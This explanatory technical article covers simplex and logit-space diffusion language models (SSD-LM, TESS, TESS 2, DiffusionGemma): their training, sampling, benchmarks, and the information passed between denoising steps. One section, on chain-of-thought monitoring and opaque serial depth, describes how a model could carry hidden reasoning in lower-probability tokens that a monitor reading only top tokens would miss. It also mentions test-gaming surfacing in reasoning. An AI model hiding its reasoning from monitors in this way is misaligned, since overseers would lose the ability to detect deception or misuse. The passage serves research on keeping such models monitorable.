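# Language models that diffuse over vocabulary distributions, and whether their intermediate states can be read

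## What does it mean to diffuse over a vocabulary distribution?

A diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by removing noise. It starts with a random state at every position in a passage and revises all the positions together, over many steps, until each holds a word. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write from left to right, one unit at a time, and cannot revise a unit after writing it. Diffusion came to language from image generation, and it is awkward to apply to text because words are choices from a list rather than quantities like the brightness of a pixel.

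Simplex diffusion, or logit-space diffusion, is one way around that difficulty. At each position the model keeps a vector with one entry for every word in its vocabulary, and both the noise and the correction act on those entries. *SSD-LM* (Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced the first of the main examples, followed by TESS and TESS 2. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, is a related hybrid that passes sampled words between steps, together with a summary of the probabilities they were sampled from. The most direct evidence on what such intermediate states contain comes from this hybrid, and it applies to SSD-LM and TESS only by analogy.

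### From words to a point on the simplex

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). Suppose a network with only the five tokens below has to fill the gap in "She drank her ___". For each token it outputs a logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1.

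| Token | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 3 | 20.09 | 0.654 | (4, 1) |
| coffee | 2 | 7.39 | 0.241 | (4, 3) |
| milk | 1 | 2.72 | 0.089 | (4, 2) |
| rain | −1 | 0.37 | 0.012 | (0, 5) |
| of | −2 | 0.14 | 0.004 | (−4, 0) |

The probabilities form a vocabulary distribution. Adding 10 to all five logits would not change it, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

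The simplex is the set of all vocabulary distributions. For three tokens it is a triangle, and for five it is a four-dimensional solid, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so any four determine the fifth. Each corner puts all the probability on one token, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for "tea". Ordinary text is a sequence of corners, one for each token. Every other point spreads the probability over two or more tokens, and the point in the table lies some way from the "tea" corner, towards "coffee".

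Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. The table uses invented pairs of numbers, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, whose values are learned in training. A network that receives a distribution instead of a token needs an embedding for the whole distribution. The usual choice is the soft embedding, the average of all token embeddings weighted by the distribution, which here is (3.92, 1.61). Han and colleagues use soft embeddings to feed noisy distributions into SSD-LM. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) gives the same formula for the summary that DiffusionGemma carries from one step to the next.

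The averaging can lose information. An even split between "tea" and "coffee" has the soft embedding (4, 2), which is also the embedding of "milk". Such a simple collision is much less likely in DiffusionGemma, whose vectors have 2,816 entries. But some distributions must still share a vector, because the averaging reduces 262,144 probabilities to 2,816 numbers.

### Adding noise and taking it away

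The forward half of a diffusion model destroys data by a fixed recipe. If $x_0$ is a clean vector, its noised version at time $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, an independent draw from a bell curve for each entry. The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ grows, so the data fade while the noise swells. SSD-LM has a cosine schedule: $\bar\alpha_t$ is, apart from a tiny offset, the squared cosine of an angle that opens steadily from zero to a right angle. Half-way along, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and the two coefficients are equal.

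Suppose "tea" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, a value that the cosine schedule reaches about two fifths of the way along. The data then have a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. If the five noise draws are −0.5, 0.9, 0.2, −1.1 and 0.4, the result is (0.50, 0.54, 0.12, −0.66, 0.24). "Coffee" now has the largest entry. The vector is also no longer on the simplex, since one entry is negative and the sum is 0.74. Han and colleagues avoid leaving the simplex by adding noise to logits, which can take any value, and then applying softmax.

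The other half is a network that learns to undo the corruption. Each training step picks a random $t$, corrupts a piece of real text to that level, and adjusts the network's weights to improve its estimate of the original. The network can predict either the noise or the clean data, since each can be computed from the other given $x_t$. Han and colleagues score SSD-LM by the log-probability it assigns to the true tokens. They first tried squared distance, the usual measure for images, but it did not work in their pilot study.

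Generation starts from pure noise, $x_T$. At each step the network takes the noisy state and predicts a distribution for the clean token at every position. In SSD-LM the sampler then builds a clean-looking vector from that prediction and adds fresh noise to it at a slightly lower level, $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. After the last step, the token with the largest entry at each position becomes the text. Each step therefore involves two different vectors over the vocabulary, the noisy state that goes in and the predicted distribution that comes out. A claim that "the state is readable" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one it concerns.

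Here, time runs from $t = T$, pure noise, down to $t = 0$, clean text. A flow is a model closely related to diffusion that learns a velocity carrying noise to data along a continuous path. Papers on flows reverse the direction of time. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Davis, Roos and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts noise at $t = 0$ and data at $t = 1$. Engels and colleagues also count DiffusionGemma's denoising steps upwards, so their $t = 1$ is the first step away from noise.

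### Why text resists Gaussian noise

Pixel values and tokens are both discrete, but only pixel values record an underlying physical quantity, so a pixel that is slightly too bright is still nearly right. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes text as categorical, meaning that the vocabulary is an unstructured set with no order or distance among its members. Neighbouring tokens also don't resemble each other as neighbouring pixels do, even when one makes the other likely, as "New" does "York".

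A larger vocabulary makes the problem worse, and *CANDI* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2025) quantifies the effect. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a one-hot vector, which has 1 at the true token and 0 elsewhere, and measures the damage in two ways. The first is the probability that some wrong token now has the largest entry. The second is the share of wrong tokens whose entries exceed the true token's, which is $\Phi(-1/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the first measure depends on vocabulary size.

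Their formula implies that at σ = 0.5 the true token ranks below about 7.9 per cent of its rivals on average, however many there are. With five tokens, that is an average of 0.3 rivals, so the true token usually still ranks first. It almost never does in a vocabulary of 50,000, where about 3,900 rivals rank above it. SSD-LM reaches the same ratio of noise to signal half-way through its schedule, because it writes +K for the true token and −K for every other token, and scales the noise by K. The top word of its noisy state at that point is therefore nearly always a random word, even though the right one still ranks above about 92 per cent of the vocabulary.

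Pynadath and colleagues think this mismatch is what held continuous diffusion back on text. To learn that "York" follows "New", a network must be able to identify some of the tokens in its input. When there is little enough noise for that, removing it is so easy that the network learns little. Once there is enough noise to make the task hard, the network can no longer identify any tokens.

Researchers have answered the problem in three ways, which differ in what the noise acts on.

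| What the noise acts on | Fully noised state | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of the token | All masks, or all random tokens | LLaDA, Dream; DiffusionGemma (hybrid) |
| The token's embedding | Gaussian vectors of embedding length | Diffusion-LM |
| A vector with one entry per vocabulary token | Gaussian values, one per token | SSD-LM, TESS, TESS 2 |

Discrete diffusion corrupts text by replacing tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. Masked models such as LLaDA and Dream replace more and more tokens with a blank symbol, and the network learns to fill the blanks. Uniform models substitute random tokens. In the version described in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026), the probability of finding token $v$ at a position at time $t$ is $\kappa_t + (1-\kappa_t)/V$ if $v$ is the original token and $(1-\kappa_t)/V$ otherwise, where $V$ is the vocabulary size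 and $\kappa_t$ falls from 1 to 0. The weakness of discrete diffusion is parallel sampling. The model samples the token at each position without conditioning on the other tokens sampled in the same step, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both likely, it may produce "New Angeles".

The second answer is to keep Gaussian diffusion but apply it to word embeddings. In *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) mapped each word to an embedding, added noise to the embeddings, and rounded the final vectors back to words. Each final vector should in principle lie exactly on a word's embedding, but they report that the model's output did not settle on a single word. They got better results by training the network to predict the clean embedding at every noise level, and by moving its estimate to the nearest word embedding during generation. The DiffusionGemma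 Team, who chose discrete diffusion instead, attribute the problem to geometry. They argue that words occupy a vanishingly small fraction of the embedding space, so a process that drifts into the empty part rounds to unrelated tokens. Dieleman, who worked on embedding methods himself, reports that nearly all new research moved to discrete diffusion after 2023, but that several 2026 papers dispute its advantage.

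The third answer is simplex diffusion. In SSD-LM, Han and colleagues keep the noise Gaussian and make the data continuous by representing each token as a vector with one dimension for every token in the vocabulary, so they don't have to learn a new space. A ready-made text classifier, such as one for positive sentiment, can then steer the model's output with almost no adaptation, provided it uses the same tokens. The drawback is that the vectors are as long as the vocabulary, which Dieleman calls cumbersome at the vocabulary sizes of modern models. Some newer models apply flows to one-hot vectors or move on the simplex itself.

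### A readable index and a very long list

Every number in a simplex diffusion state is attached to a word, whereas the numbers in an embedding-based state have no labels. One might therefore read the simplex state by sorting the entries and printing the top few at each step. The central question about these models is whether this works. In the five-word example, the top two tokens hold 89.5 per cent of the probability, so printing them shows most of the distribution. But DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 positions, so each step yields about 67 million probabilities, and a display of the top eight tokens per position would show only 2,048 of them. The rest may be leftover noise that the network doesn't use, or it may affect later steps.

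This matters to people who supervise AI systems by reading what the systems write. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and a human or a second model can search this chain of thought for signs of misuse or deception. Engels and colleagues note that some misbehaviour, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task, often appears only there. This monitoring depends on long reasoning having to pass through text. If a model can instead carry its intermediate results forward in the less probable words of a distribution, a monitor who reads only the most probable words could miss them.

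Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this exposure by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no state a human can interpret. They note that the tokens a text diffusion model produces at each step could count as interpretable, which would cut the chain at every step. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this depth for DiffusionGemma, at its maximum of 48 steps, and compared them with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which it derives. By these bounds, DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times Gemma 4's if nobody can read what passes between steps, and 1.1 times if people can.

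In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a model's architecture to decide whether its computation passes through readable text. They count models that pass on only tokens, such as LLaDA and Dream, as doing so, although they suspect that these models' reasoning would still be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. They don't count models that pass on a probability distribution or a blend of embeddings, and they put DiffusionGemma in this group. Engels and colleagues treat the question as an experimental one, and argue from their tests that DiffusionGemma's states are largely interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such work but expect it to become less effective as models grow.

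## How do SSD-LM, TESS and TESS 2 generate text?

Whether anyone can read the intermediate states of these models depends on what the network receives and produces at each step. TESS and TESS 2 keep SSD-LM's token encoding, noise and training loss. They mainly change how much text the model writes at once and what other inputs the network receives. SSD-LM is semi-autoregressive, meaning it writes blocks of 25 tokens from left to right but revises all the tokens within a block together.

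### Training on noisy blocks

Han and colleagues trained SSD-LM on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens, which they cut into sequences of 200 tokens. They started from the weights of RoBERTa-large, a network with 0.4 billion parameters that uses the context on both sides of each token.

1. Take a sequence and pick a random cut. The tokens before the cut are the context and stay clean. The next 25 are the block that the network must reconstruct.
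2. Replace each token in the block with its k-logit representation, a vector with +K at the token's own entry and −K at every other. SSD-LM uses K = 5.
3. Pick a random time $t$ between 1 and 5,000 and noise each k-logit vector to that level by the usual formula, but with a noise variance of K², here 25. The result is the noisy state $\tilde w_t$.
4. Apply softmax to each noisy vector and form its soft embedding. Add a further vector that encodes $t$, so that the network has a measure of how noisy its input is.
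5. Run the network on the ordinary embeddings of the context followed by the 25 soft embeddings. It outputs one set of logits for each position in the block.
6. Compute the cross-entropy, $-\sum_j \log p_\theta(w^j \mid \tilde w_t, \text{context})$, over the 25 positions, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the network gives the true token. If the network gives "tea" a probability of 0.654 and "rain" 0.012 in "She drank her ___", the penalty is 0.42 when the true word is "tea" and 4.4 when it is "rain". Han and colleagues suspect that squared error failed in their pilot study because all but one entry of the k-logit vector are −5. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a network that output −5 everywhere would be right on all but one entry while giving no information about the word.

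The size of the vocabulary also affects the network's input for a clean token. With five tokens, softmax turns the k-logit vector for "tea" into a distribution that gives "tea" 0.9998. With 50,000, each wrong token gets only $e^{-10}$ times the weight of the right one, but there are so many that the right token's share falls to about 0.31. So even without noise, less than a third of the soft embedding comes from the true word, and the rest is an average over the other tokens.

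A sharp peak in the noisy state doesn't mean that the model has settled on a word, because pure noise can produce an equally sharp one. Softmax exaggerates large values, so among 50,000 noise values with a standard deviation of 5, the ten largest typically receive more than half of the probability.

Training SSD-LM took 100,000 steps, or about six days on 32 Nvidia V100 processors. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure uses its data inefficiently. SSD-LM learns from only 25 tokens each time it processes a sequence, whereas an autoregressive model learns from all of them.

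### From a prediction to the next noisy state

To write a block, the sampler fills 25 positions with Gaussian noise of variance 25 and runs the network, which outputs a predicted distribution at each position. The network was trained on noised k-logit vectors, so the sampler has to turn each prediction into a vector of +5s and −5s before using it for the next input. Han and colleagues tried three versions of this step, called re-projection.

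Two of them use top-*p* selection, which keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the five-word example, the probabilities of "tea" and "coffee" add up to 0.895, so at *p* = 0.9 the group also includes "milk".

| Re-projection | Which tokens get +5 | Result for tea, coffee, milk, rain, of |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The most probable token | (+5, −5, −5, −5, −5) |
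| Sampling | One token drawn at random from the top-*p* group | As above about two times in three, otherwise +5 for "coffee" or "milk" |
| Multi-hot | Every token in the top-*p* group | (+5, +5, +5, −5, −5) |

The sampler then adds noise for the next, slightly cleaner level:

$$\tilde w_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat w_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,z,$$

where $\hat w_t$ is the re-projected vector and $z$ is a new draw with variance K². Suppose the sampler has drawn "tea", that $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.64, and that the five noise draws, before multiplying by K, are again −0.5, 0.9, 0.2, −1.1 and 0.4. The new state is (2.5, −1.3, −3.4, −7.3, −2.8), and softmax gives "tea" 0.97 and "coffee" 0.02. "Coffee" comes second only because it had the largest noise draw. The 0.241 that the network had given it plays no part.

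The usual sampler for image diffusion instead estimates the noise in the current state and carries a scaled copy of it into the next. Han and colleagues report that this method produced no sensible text in their early experiments. They show that its update has almost the same form as theirs, with the estimated noise in place of $z$, and say that they draw new noise to encourage exploration.

Multi-hot re-projection did worse overall than sampling. Han and colleagues conclude that it is better to commit each intermediate state to a single token. Their proposed explanation is that the network had only seen vectors with one +5 during training, and they suggest that multi-hot might work for a model trained on multi-hot vectors. Greedy re-projection gave fluent but repetitive text. The best settings all used sampling, with *p* between 0.9 and 0.99.

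Training uses 5,000 noise levels, but generation can skip most of them, and the main experiments used 1,000 or 2,500 steps. After the last step, the finished block joins the context and can no longer change, and the sampler starts on the next 25 positions.

### SSD-LM against GPT-2 and Diffusion-LM

Han and colleagues compared SSD-LM with GPT-2, a family of autoregressive models that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave each model the openings of 1,000 held-out passages from OpenWebText and collected five continuations per opening. They evaluated the continuations using MAUVE and perplexity. MAUVE compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of human ones, and a perfect match scores 100. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a separate language model. The best perplexity is the closest to that of human writing, because very low values often come from dull or repetitive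 text. The table gives results for continuations of 50 tokens.

| Text | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human continuation | 100 | 17.75 |
| GPT-2 medium (0.4 billion parameters) | 96.57 | 12.72 |
| GPT-2 xl (1.6 billion) | 97.03 | 10.33 |
| SSD-LM (0.4 billion), *p* = 0.99, 1,000 steps | 97.89 | 30.68 |
| SSD-LM, *p* = 0.9, 2,500 steps | 96.46 | 20.56 |

SSD-LM has the highest MAUVE score, but with the same settings its perplexity is far above that of human text. With more steps and a smaller *p*, its perplexity is closer to the human figure than any GPT-2 model's, but it loses the lead on MAUVE. That lead is small, and Han and colleagues picked SSD-LM's best result from at least sixteen settings and each GPT-2 model's from four. GPT-2 xl's score also varied by about 0.5 between random seeds, and they don't report this variation for SSD-LM. At 100 tokens, the gap shrinks to 97.67 against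 97.54. SSD-LM therefore seems to have been level with GPT-2 on this task, which was still a new result for a diffusion model.

The gap between SSD-LM and Diffusion-LM, which adds noise to embeddings, is larger. Han and colleagues trained both kinds of model, at about 0.1 billion parameters each, on ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories. Each model then generated the second half of 2,700 unseen passages. SSD-LM scored 87.22 on MAUVE and Diffusion-LM 46.11. SSD-LM's text had a perplexity of 22.91 and Diffusion-LM's 35.96, compared with 18.57 for the human text.

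SSD-LM started from the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model, while Diffusion-LM started from random weights. When Han and colleagues gave Diffusion-LM the BERT weights too, it collapsed, with a MAUVE score of 0.4. The experiment shows that simplex diffusion can build on a pretrained model where this embedding method could not, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between the two models comes from the simplex itself.

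SSD-LM was slow. Given 50 tokens of context, it took 25 seconds to write the next 25 tokens in 1,000 steps, or about a second per token. The step count is fixed in advance, so a block of easy words takes as long as a block of hard ones.

### Feeding the last prediction back in

SSD-LM discards each predicted distribution once it has chosen a token from it. Its successors feed that prediction back into the network at the next step, a technique called self-conditioning that comes from earlier diffusion work on discrete data. *David helps Goliath* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) added self-conditioning to SSD-2, a scaled-up SSD-LM. SSD-2 has one embedding table for the noisy state and another for the previous step's prediction, and the network receives the sum of the two soft embeddings. The prediction is the softmax of the previous logits before re-projection, so "coffee" would enter the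 next step with its probability of 0.241 unchanged.

The network must be trained to use this kind of input. In half of its training steps, SSD-2 runs twice on the same noisy block. The first pass makes a prediction without updating the network's weights, and the second pass receives that prediction as an extra input. In the other half, the network receives no earlier prediction, as at the first step of generation.

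Karimi Mahabadi, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *TESS*, found a simpler way to combine the two inputs. They average the noisy distribution and the previous prediction before any embedding takes place:

$$p_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{softmax}(s_t) + \text{softmax}(\hat s_0^{\,t+1})\right), \qquad h = E\,p_{\text{avg}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the noisy vector at the current step, $\hat s_0^{\,t+1}$ is the prediction from the previous step, $E$ is the table of token embeddings and $h$ is the vector that enters the network. The average of two vocabulary distributions is also a vocabulary distribution, so one embedding table is enough. Earlier versions of self-conditioning concatenated the two vectors and used an extra layer to shrink the result. Averaging loses the distinction between probability that came from the noise and probability that came from the network's last prediction, which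 SSD-2 preserves by using separate tables. TESS uses self-conditioning half of the time in training and throughout generation.

SSD-2 includes two further changes for speed. It reads the context from left to right only, so it can process the context once and reuse the result, which doubled training speed in a pilot run. It also skips the last 40 per cent of steps, because Han and colleagues noticed that the text hardly ever changed during them. On a task that took SSD-LM 25 seconds, an SSD-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters took 22 seconds and one with 13 billion took 48.

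### Writing the whole passage at once

SSD-LM can revise a word based on the words after it, but only within the same 25-token block. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues removed the blocks in TESS, which generates the entire output at once and can change every position until the end. They still have to choose a maximum length before generating, and they train the model to fill unused positions with padding tokens. TESS keeps SSD-LM's K = 5 and cross-entropy loss. It uses only the greedy rule for re-projection, so any variety in its output must come from the noise.

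TESS was tested on tasks in which the output depends on an input text, with a separate version trained for each task. The main comparison was with BART, an autoregressive model trained to repair damaged text. The SSD-LM versions in the table started from the same RoBERTa weights as TESS. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with a reference answer, and SARI measures how well a model simplifies a sentence. Higher is better for all three.

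| Task and measure | TESS | BART | SSD-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing questions (BLEU) | 30.2 | 30.4 | 22.9 |
| Simplifying sentences (SARI) | 54.3 | 49.9 | 36.3 |
| Writing a question about a passage (BLEU) | 19.5 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| Summarising news (ROUGE-L) | 39.7 | 40.1 | Not tested |

TESS scores close to or above BART on every task, and well above SSD-LM. This isn't entirely due to its pretrained weights, since a version that started from random weights still scored 19.0 on question writing. But TESS differs from SSD-LM both in generating the whole output at once and in using self-conditioning, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributes. These tasks are also easier to measure than open-ended writing, because much of a good paraphrase or summary is already in the input.

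That may be partly why TESS needs so few steps. Its ROUGE-L score for paraphrasing was 62.4 with 10 steps, 62.0 with 100 and 62.2 with 1,000. Its simplification score rose slightly, from 58.4 to 59.1 to 59.4. Only summarisation, which has the longest outputs, scored much lower with 10 steps (35.6) than with 100 (39.6) or 1,000 (39.7). SSD-LM was much more sensitive to the number of steps. Its score for question writing rose from 33.0 to 36.7 to 38.5, while TESS scored 38.8 with 10 steps and 38.9 with 100 or 1,000. SSD-LM also has to repeat the whole process for every block, so its 10 steps meant 50 runs of the network.

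With 100 steps, TESS was much faster than SSD-LM on long texts. It was slower than BART below about 1,000 tokens and slightly faster beyond 2,000, because BART runs once per token and TESS runs once per step.

### Scaling up and combining models

All these models were small even for their time. Han and colleagues built SSD-2 to test whether simplex diffusion would still work in larger models, and trained versions with 0.1, 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. They started from OPT, a family of autoregressive models from Meta, and trained the largest version on about 38 billion tokens of web text.

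Their main interest was in combining two models as they generate. A large general model often can't see a user's private documents, and a model small enough for the user's own machine is not very capable. Because both SSD-2 models output logits over the same vocabulary, the sampler can blend them at every step before re-projection:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{logits}_{\text{large}} + \lambda\,\text{logits}_{\text{small}},$$

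where $\lambda$ sets the small model's share. In the experiments, the second term was twice the small model's logits with the documents minus its logits without them, which amplifies whatever the documents contribute. Models that diffuse over embeddings can't blend their states so easily, because each has its own embedding space.

Han and colleagues paired the 13-billion-parameter model with one a hundredth of its size, gave only the small model a relevant Wikipedia passage, and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers out of 10. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the rating for factual accuracy rose from 9.34 to 9.64, although the small model scored only 7.26 by itself. Blending a pair of OPT models in the same way lowered the rating from 9.64 to between 9.51 and 9.57 for $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.4.

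Differences of a few tenths near the top of a ten-point scale are weak evidence, so the human comparison is more informative. Over 94 prompts, annotators preferred the SSD-2 pair 43 times and the OPT pair 25 times, with 26 draws, though they agreed only moderately.

SSD-2 performed less well as a chatbot without a partner model. GPT-4 chose its answers over OPT's by 52.3 to 47.7 per cent when neither model had instruction training and both were given one example answer. Han and colleagues left out mathematics and coding prompts because both models kept failing them. After both models were trained on the same 15,000 instructions and answers, SSD-2 won only 37.1 per cent of comparisons with OPT. It won 20 per cent against Alpaca, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. Han and colleagues attribute these results to too little training, and note that LLaMA was trained on a trillion tokens.

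### Converting Mistral 7B

*TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) also started from an autoregressive model, but kept TESS's method of writing the whole output at once. It trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as a simplex diffusion model on about 45 billion tokens. It used the same noise, greedy re-projection and averaged self-conditioning as TESS. Three other parts of the recipe deal with converting the autoregressive model to a diffusion model.

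The first is UL2 masking, which determines where noise is added in a passage. In some training examples, the noise covers short spans that make up about 15 per cent of the text. In others, it covers longer spans that make up about half, or the end of the passage, as in ordinary use. The network receives the remaining tokens without noise and reconstructs the noised ones.

The second is label shifting. An autoregressive network uses its output at one position to predict the token at the next, whereas a diffusion model normally predicts the token at the same position. Tae and colleagues kept the original model's offset of one position and found that training converged faster.

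The third change was to Mistral's attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others. It normally reaches only backwards, but TESS 2 made it work in both directions, so that every position could draw on the whole passage.

The conversion depends heavily on the starting model. In a shorter trial of about 2 billion tokens, Mistral reached a perplexity of 24.3, compared with 54.4 for the same network starting from random weights. Llama 2 reached 3,619 and Llama 3 reached 880, and neither could produce coherent text. Llama 3 was a better model than Mistral before conversion, so general quality doesn't explain the result.

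Tae and colleagues attribute the failure to the sudden change in attention, and guess that Mistral's makers may have already trained it partly with bidirectional attention. They don't conclude that Llama is unsuitable, since longer training might have been enough. Llama 3's incoherent text still scored 0.93 on MAUVE, where 1 is perfect, against Mistral's 0.95. Unless that figure is a mistake, it is a reason not to rely too heavily on MAUVE, the measure on which SSD-LM narrowly beat GPT-2.

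After the conversion, TESS 2 trained the model to follow instructions on about 326,000 examples. It later repeated the process with Mistral's version 0.3 and a newer set of instructions. For comparison, it gave each original Mistral model the same instruction training without the conversion. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers an answer to a reference answer. IFEval tests exact compliance with instructions, GSM8K tests school mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard tests a mixture of reasoning tasks, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

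| Test | TESS 2 (v0.1) | Mistral v0.1 | TESS 2 (v0.3) | Mistral v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 63.1 | 77.1 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 30.5 | 36.8 | 54.6 | 62.7 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 50.4 | 53.8 | 36.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.4 | 43.3 | 10.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 52.5 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K after special training | 66.6 | 51.2 | 59.2 | 45.6 |

TESS 2 can chat and answer factual questions about as well as some autoregressive models of its size, but it reasons much worse. One sample problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. TESS 2 wrote fluent steps, but they included "60 * 3 = 140" and arrived at 11,280 instead of the correct 540 metres.

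Part of the gap comes from the extra training data rather than from diffusion. When Tae and colleagues trained the original Mistral on the same 45 billion tokens, still as an autoregressive model, its GSM8K score fell from 52.5 to 40.7, which accounts for about 12 of the 38 points between the original Mistral and TESS 2. The rest of the gap can disappear with further training. As the last row of the table shows, both versions of TESS 2 overtook their autoregressive counterparts after training on a large set of problems modelled on GSM8K.

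The score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, also kept rising up to 1,000 steps, ten times the usual number. On AlpacaEval, however, performance dropped beyond 500 steps because the answers became repetitive. A separate reward model can steer the output during generation, which added about three points on AlpacaEval.

The main conversion took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and instruction training took another 280. TESS 2 generated a batch of eight AlpacaEval answers in 77 seconds, which is much faster than SSD-LM's one second per token. Mistral took 480 seconds, but this comparison favours diffusion because Tae and colleagues ran Mistral with unoptimised software and a limit of 2,048 tokens. They note that specialised software would make Mistral much faster.

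### The line in 2026

Mistral 7B dates from 2023, so these results don't show how a simplex model would compare with the autoregressive models of 2026. The method also hasn't become the standard one for diffusion, as Dieleman describes a shift to discrete models. TESS 2 remains useful for studying intermediate states because its code and weights are public, unlike those of SSD-2, as Tae and colleagues point out.

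Like TESS and TESS 2, DiffusionGemma uses a form of self-conditioning, carrying a soft embedding from one step to the next. It passes sampled tokens along with this embedding, whereas TESS and TESS 2 pass a re-projected vector with fresh Gaussian noise added.

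## What information passes from one denoising step to the next?

SSD-LM, a simplex diffusion model, passes only its chosen tokens from one denoising step to the next. Its network predicts a distribution over the vocabulary at every position, but re-projection keeps only the chosen token and discards the probabilities. The network's internal activations are also discarded at the end of the step. The prompt and the finished blocks are available at every step, but they stay the same throughout, so they carry no information about the previous step.

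### One token per position

The information that link carries can be measured in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. A choice among $N$ items carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so a token carries at most $\log_2(50{,}265)$, or about 15.6 bits, and a block of 25 tokens carries at most about 390. These are calculations from the sampling rule and the vocabulary size, not figures from Han and colleagues.

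The noise that SSD-LM adds afterwards carries no information from earlier steps, because the sampler draws it independently of them. The noise can change the next prediction, but only at random.

Han and colleagues steer the output by adding a classifier's adjustment to the logits before re-projection. The adjustment can affect the next step only by changing which token the sampler picks, so steering doesn't let more information pass between steps.

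SSD-LM passes forward only the tokens it chooses and nothing about the lower-ranked words, so a record of the chosen tokens contains everything that one step passes to the next. The record is long and may be hard to follow, since 1,000 steps produce 1,000 drafts of each block, or 25,000 tokens of intermediate text.

SSD-LM therefore seems to belong with token-passing models such as LLaDA and Dream under Sheffield and colleagues' test, even though it is a simplex model.

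Multi-hot re-projection passes on more information, but it drops the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. At *p* = 0.9, it produces the same vector whether the probabilities of "tea", "coffee" and "milk" are 0.654, 0.241 and 0.089 or 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32. Specifying a set of three tokens from RoBERTa's vocabulary takes at most 44.3 bits, and a set of ten takes at most 134.4.

*ShortListing Model* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar state. The model works with centroids of the simplex, which are points that give equal probability to every token in a set. Its design is inspired by gradually pruning a list of candidates.

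### How much of the token the noise hides

For most of the generation process, SSD-LM's network receives far less than 15.6 bits per position, because the noise obscures the sampler's choice. In the noisy state, the chosen token's entry is on average $2K\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ higher than the others, while the noise has a standard deviation of $K\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the size of the gap relative to the noise:

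$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The noisy state can carry at most $d^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits about the token, by a standard bound for Gaussian noise. The table shows this bound for SSD-LM's cosine schedule, with a maximum of 15.6 bits.

| Share of steps completed | $\bar\alpha_t$ | Gap $d$ | Most bits per position | Most bits per block of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 2 |
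| 25% | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 72 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 4.8 | 15.6 | 390 |

Over the first tenth of the process, each step starts almost from scratch, because the network receives at most about two bits of information about the whole previous draft. The value of K doesn't change this, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

The noise doesn't limit a human reader in the same way, because a program can save each chosen token before the sampler adds noise to it. A reader who has only the noisy state can learn much less, because the state's highest entry is nearly always a random word until about halfway through denoising.

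### A second path through self-conditioning

Self-conditioning gives SSD-2, TESS and TESS 2 a second path for information between steps. In SSD-2, this path carries the whole predicted distribution, including the probabilities of words the sampler didn't choose. It is less clear whether it does so in TESS and TESS 2.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues mark the previous prediction in their averaging formula with a hat, and they use the same mark for the re-projected vector of +5s and −5s. Read literally, the formula therefore feeds back only the chosen token. But they also describe self-conditioning as reusing the model's earlier estimate, which could mean the raw logits.

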